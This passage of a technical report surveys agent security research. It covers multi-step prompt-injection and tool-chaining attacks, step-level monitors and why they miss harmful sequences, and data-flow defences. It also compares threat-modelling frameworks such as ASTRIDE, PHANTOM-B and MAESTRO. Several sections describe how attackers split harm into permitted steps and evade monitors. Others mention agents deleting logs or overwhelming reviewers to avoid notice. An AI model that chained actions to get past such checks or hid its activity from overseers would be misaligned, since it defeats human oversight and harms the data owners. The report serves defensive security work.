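All six models have since had successors. *AgentCanary* (2026) tested twelve models with attacks spread over several sessions of harmless-looking operations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ended in an unsafe outcome in 41.6% of cases, compared with 27.3% for GPT-5.4 and 24.7% for Claude Opus 4.6. Seven of the twelve models exceeded 50%. The newer models from the large American laboratories did better, but an attack that works about one time in four is still a serious weakness. *Chaining Skills to Hijack LLM Agents* (2026) reports unwanted actions in 74.2% of 690 attempts on six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5.

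The best evidence on how dividing a task affects agents' behaviour comes from programming. *MOSAIC-Bench* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) tested nine coding agents on 199 sets of three work tickets. Each ticket looked like routine engineering, but the three changes together left a security hole. The agents produced exploitable code in 53.3% (Claude Opus 4.6) to 85.9% (GPT-5.3) of the sets, and refused only twice. When the researchers asked four of the agents for the same vulnerabilities in one direct request, the rates of exploitable code were between 0% and 20.4%. A program checked for each hole by attacking the finished software, so these results do not depend on a model's judgement.

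Researchers have produced harm through permitted steps in most of the models they tried, so it does not depend on a rare weakness in one model. But benchmark designers choose cases that can work. Steinberg and Gal kept about half of their candidates and warn against treating their figures as a base rate for ordinary tickets.

*AgentFlow* (2026) analysed the code of 5,399 real agent projects and found a risky path from a prompt to a tool in 238 of them, or 4.4%. Those 238 projects had 4,357 such paths, an average of about 18 each, and the most common risk was that the tool could send something out. The true share is probably higher, because a manual check of 100 agents that had powerful tools but no reported path found nine missed risks. A path in the code gives an attacker an opportunity, but it does not show that anyone has used it.

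### Why checking each step cannot settle it

*Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that takes three steps, each routine in office work. It finds a confidential strategy document, looks up a contact at another company and emails him the document.

A check that examines one tool call at a time must treat the same call the same way wherever it occurs. Searching for files, looking up contacts and sending attachments are all part of legitimate work, so the check can't block any of them without blocking that work too. It must therefore allow all three, even when the sequence is harmful. A more accurate classifier does not solve this, because the missing information is not in the call. The last call shows that there is an attachment, but not whether it is confidential or whether the recipient is an outsider.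 The agent came across those facts earlier, and a check can use them only if they were recorded.

Other researchers have reached the same conclusion by studying different attacks. *AgentDrift* (2026) treats detecting prompt injection as a sequence problem, in which a monitor judges each step against the user's task and everything before it. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of 98 papers, lists attacks made of valid-looking steps as a gap in step-level checks.

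To catch these attacks, a monitor could read the whole history before every step, but in a run of 24 steps it would read 1 + 2 + … + 24 = 300 steps instead of 24, and it can still miss many attacks. Wang and colleagues, some of whom also built AgentLAB, ran tool-chaining attacks that always succeeded against an unprotected agent based on GPT-5.1. When a small, untrained model monitored the agent by reading the full history, 62.5% still succeeded. They then trained the small model to keep short notes on security-relevant details, such as whether a document was confidential, and to judge each step against those notes. This cut the success rate to 8.3%, while the agent still completed 94.4% of its legitimate tasks. Attackers who knew how the defence worked succeeded 12.5% of the time. The test set was small, however. All the attack rates in this comparison are multiples of 1/24, which suggests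 that 8.3% means two successes in 24 attempts.

The results for coding agents in MOSAIC-Bench are similar. When all three tickets stayed in one conversation, GPT-5.4's rate fell by only 2.0 percentage points, to 59.8%, and the largest drop for any agent was 22.6 points. Separate models that reviewed the combined changes approved 24.8% of the vulnerable ones on average. Five reviewers told to think like attackers and name a specific weakness approved only 3.0% to 17.6%. This somewhat overstates the gain, because the researchers chose the tickets partly for getting past ordinary reviewers. It still suggests that seeing the whole sequence helps most when the reviewer also asks what the steps do together.

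### Forbidden combinations

An analyst at the design stage has no history to read and must consider what the agent might do. Suppose the agent has 20 tools. A component review with STRIDE's six categories asks 20 × 6 = 120 questions about them. If the analyst instead wanted to examine every ordered sequence of two to six calls, with repeats allowed, the count would be

20² + 20³ + 20⁴ + 20⁵ + 20⁶ = 67,368,400.

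At one sequence per second, day and night, that takes more than two years. Adding a single tool adds another 22.7 million sequences. The count also treats every call of the same tool as identical, although an email to a colleague differs greatly from an email to a competitor.

Listing the dangerous sequences is not much more promising. *AgentTrust* (2026) describes a monitor that looks for chains of harmless-looking steps that end in a data leak. According to Wang and colleagues, the monitor compares the session with seven predefined chains, so an attacker can look for a chain that is not on the list.

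The analyst can do better by stating which combinations of tool calls must never occur. One such rule is "no external message after private data and untrusted text have been read". It combines the three ingredients of Willison's "lethal trifecta" and applies however many other calls come in between. To enforce it, the program around the agent only has to track whether the agent has read private data and whether it has read untrusted text during the session. Once both are true, the program refuses any call that sends something out. *ToolGuardian* (2026) uses written rules of this kind, such as one against accessing sensitive local data and then opening a network connection.

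The analyst then only has to label the tools. Each of the 20 needs a decision on whether it can return private data, whether it can return text from outsiders and whether it can send anything out, which makes 60 yes-or-no decisions. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) similarly divides tools into trusted retrieval, untrusted retrieval and action, and counts reading email as untrusted. A wrong label can make the rule fail without anyone noticing, for example if the analyst doesn't realise that displaying an image can send data out, as it did in EchoLeak.

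The rule would also block legitimate work. Fabrikam's reporting agent reads salespeople's files and queries the bonus table every week, so it could never email the report to an outside auditor. More importantly, the rule would miss many of AgentLAB's tool-chaining attacks, in which the user gives the harmful instructions and the agent may never read untrusted text. A company worried about its own staff or stolen accounts needs a separate rule, such as requiring a second person to approve sending a confidential document outside the company. Some harm involves no data flow. For example, an agent can destroy the last copy of a file through a series of permitted deletions, and only a rule about the state of the files, such as "keep at least one backup", would prevent it.

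### Following the data

A finer rule follows the data itself instead of the session. This is taint tracing, a form of information-flow control, which *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) traces back to work by Denning in 1976. At Fabrikam it would work like this:

1. The surrounding program labels data where it enters. Text from a salesperson's file gets the label "untrusted", and figures from the bonus table get "private".
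2. Anything that the agent derives from labelled data inherits the labels. A report that draws on both sources carries both.
3. Before a tool sends data out of the company, the program checks the labels on that data. It refuses to send this report to an outside address, whatever reason the model gives.

The agent could still send the auditor a different document that carries neither label, which the session rule would have blocked.

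Inheritance is the difficult part. In ordinary software, the code shows which inputs affect a result. With a language model, any sentence in the context may have influenced any word of the output. If the program assumes that every input did, one outside email makes everything the agent writes afterwards untrusted, and the finer rule becomes no more precise than the session rule. If the program looks only for copied text, it misses secrets that the model has reworded. Cai and Wen (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, argue that tracing must also follow rewording, influence on the agent's decisions and memory from earlier sessions. Their tool did this substantially better than the earlier system FIDES in a test with 400 scenarios. It works offline, so it can audit an agent's runs but cannot stop a leak in progress.

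Another approach is to control what the model reads. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes a design with two models. One plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted text directly. The other reads that text and can only return values, which the program can then keep labelled. The paper warns that the guarantee from tracking these labels holds only where the tracking reaches, which is rarely everywhere.

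*ToolFence* (2026) shows how much checking individual values can prevent. In its example, the user authorises one $100 payment to a recipient called BillPay. Before the agent reads any outside text, a separate model turns the request into a single-use permission for this tool, recipient and amount. Later, a tool result contains a proposal to pay Mallory. Even if the agent tries to do so, an ordinary program compares the call with the permission and blocks it because the recipient is different. The program also blocks a second payment to BillPay, because the agent has already used the permission. If the agent has to look up a value first, the permission can specify which tool the value must come from.

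An allowlist of tools would have let the payment to Mallory through, since it would record only that the agent may send money. But ToolFence treats the user's request as trustworthy, so a dishonest user can obtain permission for each step of a harmful series. It also works best for values that somebody can fix in advance, such as a payee, and less well for those that nobody can, such as the wording of a report.

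### What a clean test is worth

Rules in ordinary code always give the same answer for the same input. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), which presents FIDES, contrasts such deterministic defences with training and detection methods, which only make an attack less likely. A team that relies on training or detection has to test how often attacks succeed, which takes many runs because agents are nondeterministic.

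If a malicious file makes an agent leak data in 1% of runs, and the runs are independent, the probability of at least one leak in 300 runs is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. An attacker who submits one such file every working day has an even chance of success after 69 attempts, or about 14 weeks.

The same calculation applies when a team says "we tested it and it did not happen". If an attack succeeds 1% of the time, a team that runs it ten times has a 90% chance of seeing no successes (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90). After 300 clean runs, the team can reasonably conclude that the success rate is below about 1%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean runs, and no number of clean runs shows that the rate is zero.

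Assuming that attempts are independent can overstate how much repeating them helps. In *AgentCyberRange* (2026), which tests how well agents can attack simulated networks, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 31.7% of single attempts. If it had that chance on every task and every attempt, it would have solved about 68% of the tasks at least once in three attempts (1 − 0.683³), but it solved 43.9%. The model probably succeeds at some tasks nearly every time and at others almost never, so repeating them adds little.

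Attacks on an agent can be just as uneven. An average success rate of 1% may come from one wording in a hundred that always works. A team that tests one of the other 99 can run it 300 times and never see the attack succeed. Runs also affect one another if the agent keeps a memory. And when the model's settings allow little randomness, the team may learn no more from 300 runs than from one.

In AgentLAB, the success rate of task injection against GPT-4o rose from zero to about 80% as Jiang and colleagues allowed the attacker up to five turns to adapt to the agent's responses. A test with fixed wording measures resistance only to that wording. A useful test report therefore gives the number of different wordings, the number of runs and the model version. Any likelihood rating based on it should reflect the most successful wording, since a real attacker will use that one.

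## Three rewritten versions of STRIDE: ASTRIDE, STRIDE-AI and PHANTOM-B

A team can only test for attacks it has thought of, and the names of STRIDE's six categories do not mention prompts, memory or tools. Several authors have therefore rewritten the list for AI. ASTRIDE adds a seventh category for attacks on agents. STRIDE-AI keeps the six categories but redefines them. PHANTOM-B is a separate list of eight threats, for use alongside STRIDE on the parts of a system that contain a language model. With all three, an analyst still checks a diagram against a short list, and can miss an attack path by looking at only one component at a time.

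### A seventh letter

*ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) puts an A in front of the original letters, for "AI Agent-Specific Attacks". Its main examples are prompt injection, context poisoning (planting false material in the agent's memory or working text), reasoning subversion (steering how the agent reaches a decision) and unsafe tool invocation. The paper does not define these precisely, and they overlap. For example, the email in EchoLeak was a prompt injection that also subverted the model's reasoning.

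The new category, A, also differs in kind from the original ones. Each original STRIDE category corresponds to a security property that the system loses, whatever technique the attacker uses. Prompt injection is a technique that can violate any of those properties, so an analyst will often file one incident under both A and another letter. This makes A a poor category for sorting threats, though it may still be a good reminder to check for prompt injection.

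Most of the paper is about automating the analysis, which runs as follows:

1. A team submits a picture of its system, such as a data flow diagram.
2. Three vision-language models, which take images as well as text, examine the picture separately. Each returns a list of threats, with the affected component, a severity and a countermeasure.
3. A layer of software agents collects the three lists in one prompt.
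4. OpenAI's reasoning model gpt-oss compares the lists, settles their disagreements and writes the final threat model.

To train the vision-language models, the researchers generated about 1,200 synthetic records, each with a diagram, its threats and suitable countermeasures. They used roughly 800 records for training, 200 for validation and 200 for testing. Training took 27 minutes.

Bandara and colleagues show how the models' error fell during training. The error on the validation records stayed above the error on the training records and was sometimes three times as high. They acknowledge this as a sign of overfitting, which means that a model has partly memorised its training examples. They do not report what share of the known threats the models found or how many of the findings were false, though their 200 test records would have allowed them to report both.

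The rest of the evaluation consists of examples. Before training, Llama-Vision found one threat in a diagram, a prompt injection at the prompt processor. After training, it also found context poisoning in the reasoning core and unsafe tool invocation in the module that runs tools. A second model, which the paper calls Pix2Struct in some places and Pixtral in others, also went from one finding to several. The findings and their locations are sensible, but a few examples cannot show how many threats the models missed. No measurement supports the paper's conclusion that ASTRIDE "significantly improves the accuracy of threat identification".

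The format of ASTRIDE's output matters more than its accuracy for finding attack paths. The final prompt requires gpt-oss to give each threat's category, affected component, description and countermeasure, but not what has to happen first or what the threat makes possible next. ASTRIDE is therefore an automated component review. Using three models does not help much with this, because all three were trained on the same kind of records and will tend to miss the same things.

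### Six letters with new meanings

Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz (2026), in *STRIDE-AI*, argue that traditional methods look for flaws in software that behaves predictably, whereas an AI system can fail even if all its code is secure. They reinterpret each category accordingly:

| STRIDE category | New meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Model impersonation | A service claims to offer free access to GPT-4 and records the code that users send |
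| Tampering | Data or model poisoning | An attacker plants triggers in the training data |
| Repudiation | Loss of provenance | Without logs, nobody can trace a harmful answer to its cause |
| Information disclosure | Model inversion | Repeated queries to a medical model reconstruct patients' data |
| Denial of service | Resource exhaustion | Inputs force the model to use as much computing power as possible |
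| Elevation of privilege | Alignment bypass | A prompt gets the model to produce content that its safety training forbids |

These meanings suit an organisation that trains or hosts a model, but they suit an agent less well because several are narrower than the originals. Model inversion recovers what a model learned in training, whereas EchoLeak disclosed documents that the search had just fetched. An analyst who replaced the old table with the new one would have no category for that attack's central harm.

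The analyst first draws the data flows and marks "Probabilistic Trust Boundaries" on them, then applies the table at each boundary, draws attack trees and chooses countermeasures by risk score. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz never define these boundaries. The term seems to mean a boundary whose check works only some of the time, such as a classifier that catches most injected prompts. Marking such boundaries could be useful if the team wrote the measured failure rate beside each one. Two independent filters that each let through 15% of attacks would together let through 0.15 × 0.15 = 2.25%. But real filters often fail on the same wording, so the true figure would usually be higher. The paper gives no failure rates for boundaries and no rule for combining them.

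Their risk score is likelihood times impact, each rated from 1 to 5. Likelihood is 1 for an attack that needs large resources and has no public tools, and 5 for one that a beginner can run with automated tools. Impact ranges from a negligible loss of quality to a catastrophe such as a leak of personal data. A score of 20 or more is critical, 12 to 19 is high, 6 to 11 is medium, and anything below 6 is low. An attack with the worst possible impact and the lowest likelihood therefore scores 5 and counts as low, the kind of ranking Microsoft's guidance advises against.

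The researchers tried the method on a chatbot that answered questions about a fictional company's products and read customers' emails. The chatbot was built on Llama-3-8b, a small model. They wrote ten adversarial prompts in each of five categories and ran each prompt three times, for a total of 150 runs. They then added two defences. The first strips markup from retrieved documents, and the second wraps retrieved text in tags that identify it as a customer's email.

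| Type of attack | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Payload splitting (an instruction in scattered fragments) | 90% | 20% |
| Role-play escalation | 85% | 20% |
| Context manipulation | 80% | 15% |
| Indirect injection | 75% | 10% |
| Direct jailbreak | 70% | 10% |
| Overall | 80% | 15% |

The fall from 80% to 15% reported in the abstract therefore matches the results, where both figures are the exact averages of the five rows. However, some rows contain percentages that are impossible with 30 runs each. An entry of 15% would mean 4.5 successes, and 75% and 85% also give fractions. Rounding to the nearest five percentage points would explain these entries, but the paper does not mention rounding. It is also unclear why direct jailbreaks succeeded so much less often, since users normally type them into the chat and both defences, as described, affect only retrieved text.

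Even if the figures are right, they measure two common defences on one small model. The threat model helped by identifying the emails as a route for attack. Ordinary STRIDE might have identified them too, but the researchers did not compare the two. They also do not report testing an attacker who adapts to the tags, and adaptation made a great difference in AgentLAB.

The risk score fell from 20 (4 × 5) to 10 (2 × 5), or from critical to medium. But the likelihood scale depends on the tools and skill an attack requires, and the tags don't make those tools less available. If the analysts had lowered the likelihood only to 3, the score would have been 15 and the risk still high. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz acknowledge that the scoring relies heavily on the analyst's judgement and that a single sandbox test limits what they can conclude.

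In the most dramatic result, the chatbot read a malicious email and generated a reply saying that it had made a customer an administrator, along with a list of users and their passwords. The paper describes no tool that would have let it change user rights or query such a list, so the model may have invented the reply. The test shows that the model followed instructions in an email, which is the first step of an attack path.

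An older method has the same name. Mauri and Damiani presented it at a 2021 conference in *STRIDE-AI* and extended it in *Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE* (2022). The 2026 paper lists neither work in its references, and the ASTRIDE paper credits the older method to "Zhou et al." in its text.

Mauri and Damiani's STRIDE-AI covers machine learning in general and starts from assets such as training data, labels and trained models. The team doing the threat modelling asks how each asset could fail, using failure mode and effects analysis, a method that military and aerospace engineers developed. It then asks which security property the failure would violate and uses that property to identify the STRIDE category.

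Their main example is a system that predicts hardware failures at solar power stations. For tampering with the training data, they draw a tree with two branches, in which an attacker either adds false measurements or changes the labels on real ones. Devices at the power stations sign the measurements, so the analyst can delete the first branch. The second remains because the company adds the labels after the devices sign. The analyst finds this weakness by considering the order of the steps, and the original tampering category is enough to describe it.

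### Eight prompts beside STRIDE

Adam Shostack had doubts about using STRIDE for machine learning before he wrote an alternative. An earlier post on the Shostack + Friends Blog discusses perturbation attacks, in which small changes to an input, such as a medical image, cause a model to misread it. According to the post, the attacker's action counts as tampering, but a STRIDE analysis is unlikely to find such attacks unless the analysts have special training.

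Shostack (2026), in *PHANTOM-B*, leaves STRIDE unchanged and offers a second list for teams that use a language model, whether they run it themselves or call a provider's:

| Threat | Meaning |
|---|---|
| **P**rompt injection | The model treats input as instructions, which may come from a user, sit in a document or arrive in several messages |
| **H**allucination | The output contradicts facts, mathematics or common sense, like a reference to a book that does not exist |
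| **A**nthropomorphization | People treat the model as a thinking being and expect it to feel guilt or to obey "do not do X" as a person would |
| **N**on-explainability | Nobody can establish why the model gave an answer, and its own explanation is only a plausible story |
| **T**raining issues | Bad training data affects the output, either by accident or because somebody poisoned it |
| **O**ver-reliance | People accept the output without checking it, or let the model act without oversight |
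| **M**issing security engineering | The team neglects the ordinary security work, including threat modelling of the whole system |
| **B**iases | The model's output is skewed, for example against women in hiring, which may break the law |

Only prompt injection and deliberate poisoning are attacks. The other entries are mostly model failures or user mistakes. PHANTOM-B therefore covers harm that STRIDE was never meant to find, such as a recruitment tool that rejects good applicants with no attacker involved. But it covers less of the later stages of an attack, which it largely leaves to STRIDE through the letter M.

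Shostack applies STRIDE to the entire diagram and PHANTOM-B only to the parts around the model. He compares PHANTOM-B to a photographer's fixed lens, which does one job well. According to Shostack + Friends Blog's *Threat Modeling LLMs* (2026), a recap of his talk at the Black Hat security conference, teams working through the existing AI catalogues kept rediscovering threats that STRIDE already covers. He therefore removed whatever standard security engineering should catch. He also left out defences, because they change faster than the threats.

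Shostack intends the eight entries as "prompts, rather than categories". A team uses them to get from a general threat to a specific one in its own system, and the result does not have to fit neatly under a letter. Teams can therefore avoid arguing over whether prompt injection is tampering or elevation of privilege. The same approach would work for STRIDE. Loren Kohnfelder, who co-wrote the original STRIDE paper, was among those who gave feedback on PHANTOM-B.

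There is little evidence for PHANTOM-B so far. In *Why PHANTOM-B?*, Shostack writes that a team can apply it in under an hour and that he developed and validated it with large cloud companies and major banks. He publishes no results from that work, and he sells training in threat modelling. He presents his comparison with other tools as opinion. He rates PHANTOM-B as easy to learn and MAESTRO as very hard, but marks three of MAESTRO's five columns "not evaluated".

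### Five domains and six defences

*Securing Agentic AI* (Narajala and Narayan, 2025) organises threats by what an agent does instead of by STRIDE's categories. Its Advanced Threat Framework for Autonomous AI Agents (ATFAA) groups nine threats into five domains. A companion framework, SHIELD, provides six defences.

| ATFAA domain | Threat | STRIDE category | Main SHIELD defences |
|---|---|---|---|
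| Cognitive architecture | Hijacked reasoning | Tampering | Heuristic monitoring |
| | Corrupted or drifting goals | Tampering | Heuristic monitoring |
| Temporal persistence | Poisoned memory and belief loops | Tampering, information disclosure | Integrity verification |
| Operational execution | Unauthorised actions | Elevation of privilege | Segmentation, escalation control |
| | Manipulated computing resources | Denial of service | Segmentation |
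| Trust boundaries | False identities | Spoofing | Escalation control, segmentation, integrity verification |
| | Abuse of people's trust in the agent | Spoofing | Decentralised oversight |
| Governance | Flooding reviewers with alerts | Denial of service | Decentralised oversight |
| | Evading logs and attribution | Repudiation | Logging immutability, heuristic monitoring |

The STRIDE column is ATFAA's own. All nine threats fit into the six categories, which supports the view that the old labels are broad enough for agents. ATFAA adds detail about how the threats arise. Few analysts would think of an overworked reviewer when they read "denial of service", or get from "tampering" to a belief loop, in which an agent stores a false conclusion, later retrieves it as evidence and so becomes more confident in it.

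Segmentation separates an agent's tools, data and runtime environments. Heuristic monitoring compares the agent's behaviour with a normal baseline, and integrity verification uses cryptographic checks to detect changes to code, models or memory. Escalation control grants each permission only when the agent needs it. Logging immutability keeps records that nobody can alter, and decentralised oversight divides approval among several people or systems.

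Some of these defences are poorly suited to their threats. For example, a cryptographic check can show that nobody has altered a note since the agent wrote it, but in a belief loop the agent wrote the false note itself, so the note passes the check.

The entry on unauthorised actions is the most relevant to attack paths, because Narajala and Narayan explicitly include series of individually harmless operations. They recommend segmentation and escalation control against this threat. Segmentation helps if it separates the tool that reads secrets from the tool that sends mail. Escalation control checks each sensitive call in context, so its value depends on whether that context includes what the agent read earlier. Heuristic monitoring can learn the usual sequences of tool calls, so it is the obvious defence against an unusual sequence, but they do not assign it to this threat.

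They describe ATFAA as mainly theoretical. It rests on published research, known incidents and a review by seven experts, without extensive attack testing on live systems. The ratings also do little to set priorities, since seven of the nine threats are rated at least "high" for likelihood. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) judges the framework strongest on infrastructure and trust boundaries. It finds coverage weakest in areas that include the model's internal behaviour, client-side web security and the design of the interface, the route through which data leaked in EchoLeak.

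### One email assistant

Suppose Fabrikam's sales manager has an assistant that reads her mail, searches the company's files and sends replies. An outsider writes to her, and his email contains an instruction to reply with the bonus table. The rewritten versions of STRIDE would describe the attack roughly like this:

| Step | ASTRIDE | STRIDE-AI (2026) | PHANTOM-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant follows the instruction in the email | A: prompt injection | Elevation of privilege, as alignment bypass | Prompt injection |
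| It fetches the bonus table with the manager's rights | A: unsafe tool invocation | No close match | Over-reliance: what does the model control? |
| It sends the table to the outsider | Information disclosure | No close match | Missing security engineering, which leads back to STRIDE |

All three have a name for the first step. ASTRIDE can also name the second, but as a separate finding on another component, so the analyst has to notice that the first step leads to the second. The 2026 version of STRIDE-AI would probably label the whole attack an alignment bypass, as it did in the chatbot test. That label does not show which data escapes or how.

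Shostack's account of prompt injection shows why the first step is not enough. He compares prompt injection to opening the calculator on somebody else's Windows computer, the traditional way to prove that an attacker can run code there. The calculator is harmless, but it matters what else the attacker could have run. To find out what an attacker could do through an agent, the analyst has to ask after each step what the agent can now do with what it has just read.

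PHANTOM-B comes closest to including this question. It has eight letters but nine questions, and the extra one is whether the team controls what data the model can access and where that information can be disclosed. This connects the second and third rows of the table. It would be a good question for any agent, but it has no letter, so someone working from memory could easily forget it.

*Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* expands the STRIDE entries without adding a new letter. The expanded entries link incoming data to later privileged operations and name the component that handles the transition, so the team knows where to put a control. For Fabrikam's assistant, that component would be the program that assembles the prompt.

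The new names help less when the attacker is the user, as in AgentLAB's tool-chaining attacks, because there is no injected text to find. ATFAA has an entry for chained tool calls, but Fabrikam cannot use it to determine which of its many possible chains are dangerous.

### Three older techniques on a working system

Naming a threat can still make a practical difference, as one study suggests. In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (July 2026) tried three techniques on one real system at a small or medium-sized company. The system reads customers' emails and PDF attachments and produces market reports for them. Its diagram has 10 processes, 7 data stores, 27 data flows and 2 outside parties. The researchers examined the four processes that use a language model and the data flows connected to them.

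They chose the techniques from a literature search in June 2025, which began with 337 papers and ended with eight. The search came before ASTRIDE, the 2026 version of STRIDE-AI and PHANTOM-B, so the study tested none of these. It did turn up Mauri and Damiani's method, but the researchers preferred techniques for generative AI. They selected:

- the *AI-as-a-Service framework*, which lists STRIDE threats for groups of assets such as data and models;
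- *ADMIn*, which covers attacks on datasets, models and inputs;
- *ThreatFinderAI*, a software tool that adds AI assets to the diagram and draws on outside catalogues of attacks.

The researchers applied all three themselves and compared the findings with OWASP's ten main threats to language-model applications. One of the ten, weaknesses in vector databases, did not apply to this system.

| OWASP threat | AI-as-a-Service | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
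|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | no | yes | yes |
| Sensitive information disclosure | yes | yes | yes |
| Data and model poisoning | yes | yes | yes |
| Unbounded consumption | yes | yes | yes |
| Supply chain vulnerabilities | no | no | no |
| Improper output handling | no | no | no |
| Excessive agency | no | no | no |
| System prompt leakage | no | no | no |
| Misinformation | no | no | no |

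The first row is the best evidence here for naming AI threats explicitly in a threat list. The system feeds strangers' attachments to a language model, yet prompt injection was found only with the two techniques that mention it, and not with the one built on STRIDE. Labelling may explain part of the gap, however. The AI-as-a-Service framework includes "evasion" attacks, which manipulate outside input to change a model's behaviour, and the researchers chose to count only clear matches with OWASP's terms. They also did not run ordinary STRIDE for comparison.

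Seven of the company's developers then read a report of the results and rated the techniques without having used them. They gave ThreatFinderAI the highest scores throughout. One called prompt injection "a real eye-opener", and another asked for templates, a short training session and a link to the team's ticket system. Seeing prompt injection named evidently helped these developers, though an experienced analyst may not need a separate letter for it.

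All three techniques missed five of the nine applicable threats. Two of the five occur in the later part of an attack path: excessive agency, where a model can do more than its task requires, and improper output handling, where other software uses the model's output without checking it, as Copilot's chat window did in EchoLeak. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues attribute the gaps to the techniques, which give little help with wider questions of architecture. The study's scope may also have contributed, because it ended at the data flows leaving the four processes. The customer reports continue from there to a dashboard, and an analyst who followed them would have had to ask what the dashboard does with text that a stranger's email may have influenced.

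## MAESTRO's seven layers and a test on a payments protocol

MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome) has a separate step for tracing how one finding leads to the next, which a longer list of threats does not show. The analyst divides an AI system into seven layers of technology, looks for threats in each layer, and then looks for cross-layer threats, which start in one layer and cause harm in another. Huang (2025) introduced the method in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, a February 2025 post on the blog of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association whose AI safety working groups he co-chairs.

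### Huang's objections to STRIDE and PASTA

Huang calls STRIDE a good starting point but objects that it leaves out attacks specific to AI, such as data poisoning. He adds that it represents autonomous agents poorly and does not explicitly cover how several agents interact. He praises PASTA for ranking threats by their effect on the business and for including the attacker's goals in the analysis. But he finds it laborious and possibly too rigid for modern development, and says it also lacks detailed guidance on AI weaknesses, such as model theft through repeated queries.

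Most of these objections are about missing content, which a team can add without changing its method. Mauri and Damiani covered poisoned training data under tampering, and a PASTA team can consult catalogues of AI attacks in its fourth stage. The objection about interacting agents is stronger, because a list of threats to one agent does not show what happens when a second agent acts on the first one's output. Huang's list of gaps covers unpredictable agents, misaligned goals and colluding agents, but not harm that one agent does through permitted steps, which AgentLAB's tool-chaining attacks test.

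### The seven layers

| Layer | What it contains | One of Huang's threats |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | The language model | A hidden trigger makes the model behave maliciously |
| 2. Data operations | Databases, document stores and retrieval | An attacker plants false data in the retrieval process |
| 3. Agent frameworks | The toolkits from which developers build agents | A software library contains malicious code |
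| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | Servers, containers and cloud services | An attacker overloads the servers |
| 5. Evaluation and observability | Tests, logs and monitoring | An attacker alters the monitoring data to hide an incident |
| 6. Security and compliance | Security controls, including AI agents that act as guards | An attacker evades an AI guard |
| 7. Agent ecosystem | Users, business applications and other agents | Someone adds a malicious agent to the registry where users look for agents |

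Huang describes Layer 6 as vertical because security controls apply to all the other layers, so it is not really a level between 5 and 7.

He lists 50 threats, 13 of them in layer 7. Prompt injection does not appear by name in any of the seven lists. He mentions it only later, as a risk for chatbots that accept almost any input. The closest entries are false data in the retrieval process and, in layer 7, the manipulation of an agent into misusing its tools. An analyst who followed the lists literally could therefore miss the best-known attack on agents.

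### How analysts look for cross-layer threats

Huang's method has six steps. The team divides the system into layers, identifies threats in each one, looks for cross-layer threats, rates the risks, plans countermeasures, and then implements them and monitors the system. For the cross-layer step, he tells analysts to consider how a weakness in one layer could affect the others through their interactions. He names five kinds of cross-layer threat: supply chain attacks, an intruder's movement between layers, privilege escalation, data leaks, and misaligned goals that spread from agent to agent. In his example, an attacker breaks into a container (layer 4) and adds false data to the agent's data store (layer 2), which corrupts the model at its next update (layer 1).

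A later open-source MAESTRO playbook gives much fuller instructions. According to its opening chapter, *Overview*, the playbook draws on a 2025 OWASP guide as well as the Alliance's work, and the method is probably excessive for a simple call to a model with no tools, memory or autonomy. The playbook has ten phases. In phase 2, the team maps the components to layers, then it examines likely attackers, trust boundaries and the routes of valuable data. The team doesn't look for threats until phase 6, when it searches within each layer and then across layers. Prompt injection is first on the checklist for layer 1.

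For the search across layers, the analyst compares the system with seven patterns. He then traces data flows from one layer to another, looks for chains of trust that lead from less trusted to more trusted parts, and checks for confused deputies and failures that spread. MAESTRO's *Cross-Layer Threat Scenarios* sets out the patterns:

| Pattern | Layers |
|---|---|
| The model invents a rule, and the agent later retrieves it and acts on it | 1, 2, 3 |
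| A flaw in the agent framework lets an attacker change a workflow and bypass approval | 3, 4, 6 |
| Poisoned data leads to wrong decisions that spread to other agents | 2, 3, 7 |
| A compromised agent deletes log entries and escapes notice | 3, 5, 6 |
| Each compromised component gives access to the next | All |
| A user gets an agent to do what he may not do himself | 3, 6, 7 |
| An agent produces more output than its human reviewers can check | 5, 7 |

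The playbook works through the first pattern with an invented agent that handles expense claims:

1. The model (layer 1) makes up a rule that claims under $1,000 need no receipt. The real policy requires a receipt above $25.
2. The agent keeps the rule in its memory. The retrieval system (layer 2) later returns it as if it came from a policy document.
3. An employee claims $950 without a receipt. The agent (layer 3) finds the invented rule, approves the claim and triggers the payment.

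A reviewer of layer 1 would note that models sometimes generate false information. A reviewer of layer 2 would protect the stored documents from outsiders but probably not from the company's own model. A reviewer of layer 3 would see the agent call the approval tool correctly. Each reviewer examines only one part, as in Schneider's imagined review of Copilot.

The pattern would prompt an analyst to look for this threat, but an analyst could also find it without the layers. Checking for tampering under STRIDE involves listing who can write to the store, and that list will include the model if the data flow diagram has an arrow from the agent back to the store it reads. Sorting the components into layers will not add that arrow if it is missing.

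### A network-monitoring agent

In *Securing Agentic AI* (August 2025), Zambare, Thanikella and Liu tried MAESTRO on a working prototype they built, an agent that monitors a computer network. (The paper shares its main title with the one by Narajala and Narayan that introduced ATFAA.) One of the agent's modules captures data packets, and others measure performance and look for attacks. A language model interprets the results and recommends a response, and a dashboard shows the operator what is happening. Another module sets the length of each capture using a file of past attacks.

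The language model is in layer 1, the data pipelines in layer 2, and the planning logic in layer 3. The servers are in layer 4, the logs and dashboard in layer 5, the access controls in layer 6, and the operators and any outside agents in layer 7.

The researchers identified ten threats, rated each from 1 to 3 for likelihood, impact and exploitability (how easily an attacker could carry it out), and multiplied the three ratings. Resource exhaustion, which overloads the agent, scored the maximum of 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. Knowledge base poisoning, which plants false information in the agent's records, scored 3 × 3 × 1 = 9. The researchers then tested both threats.

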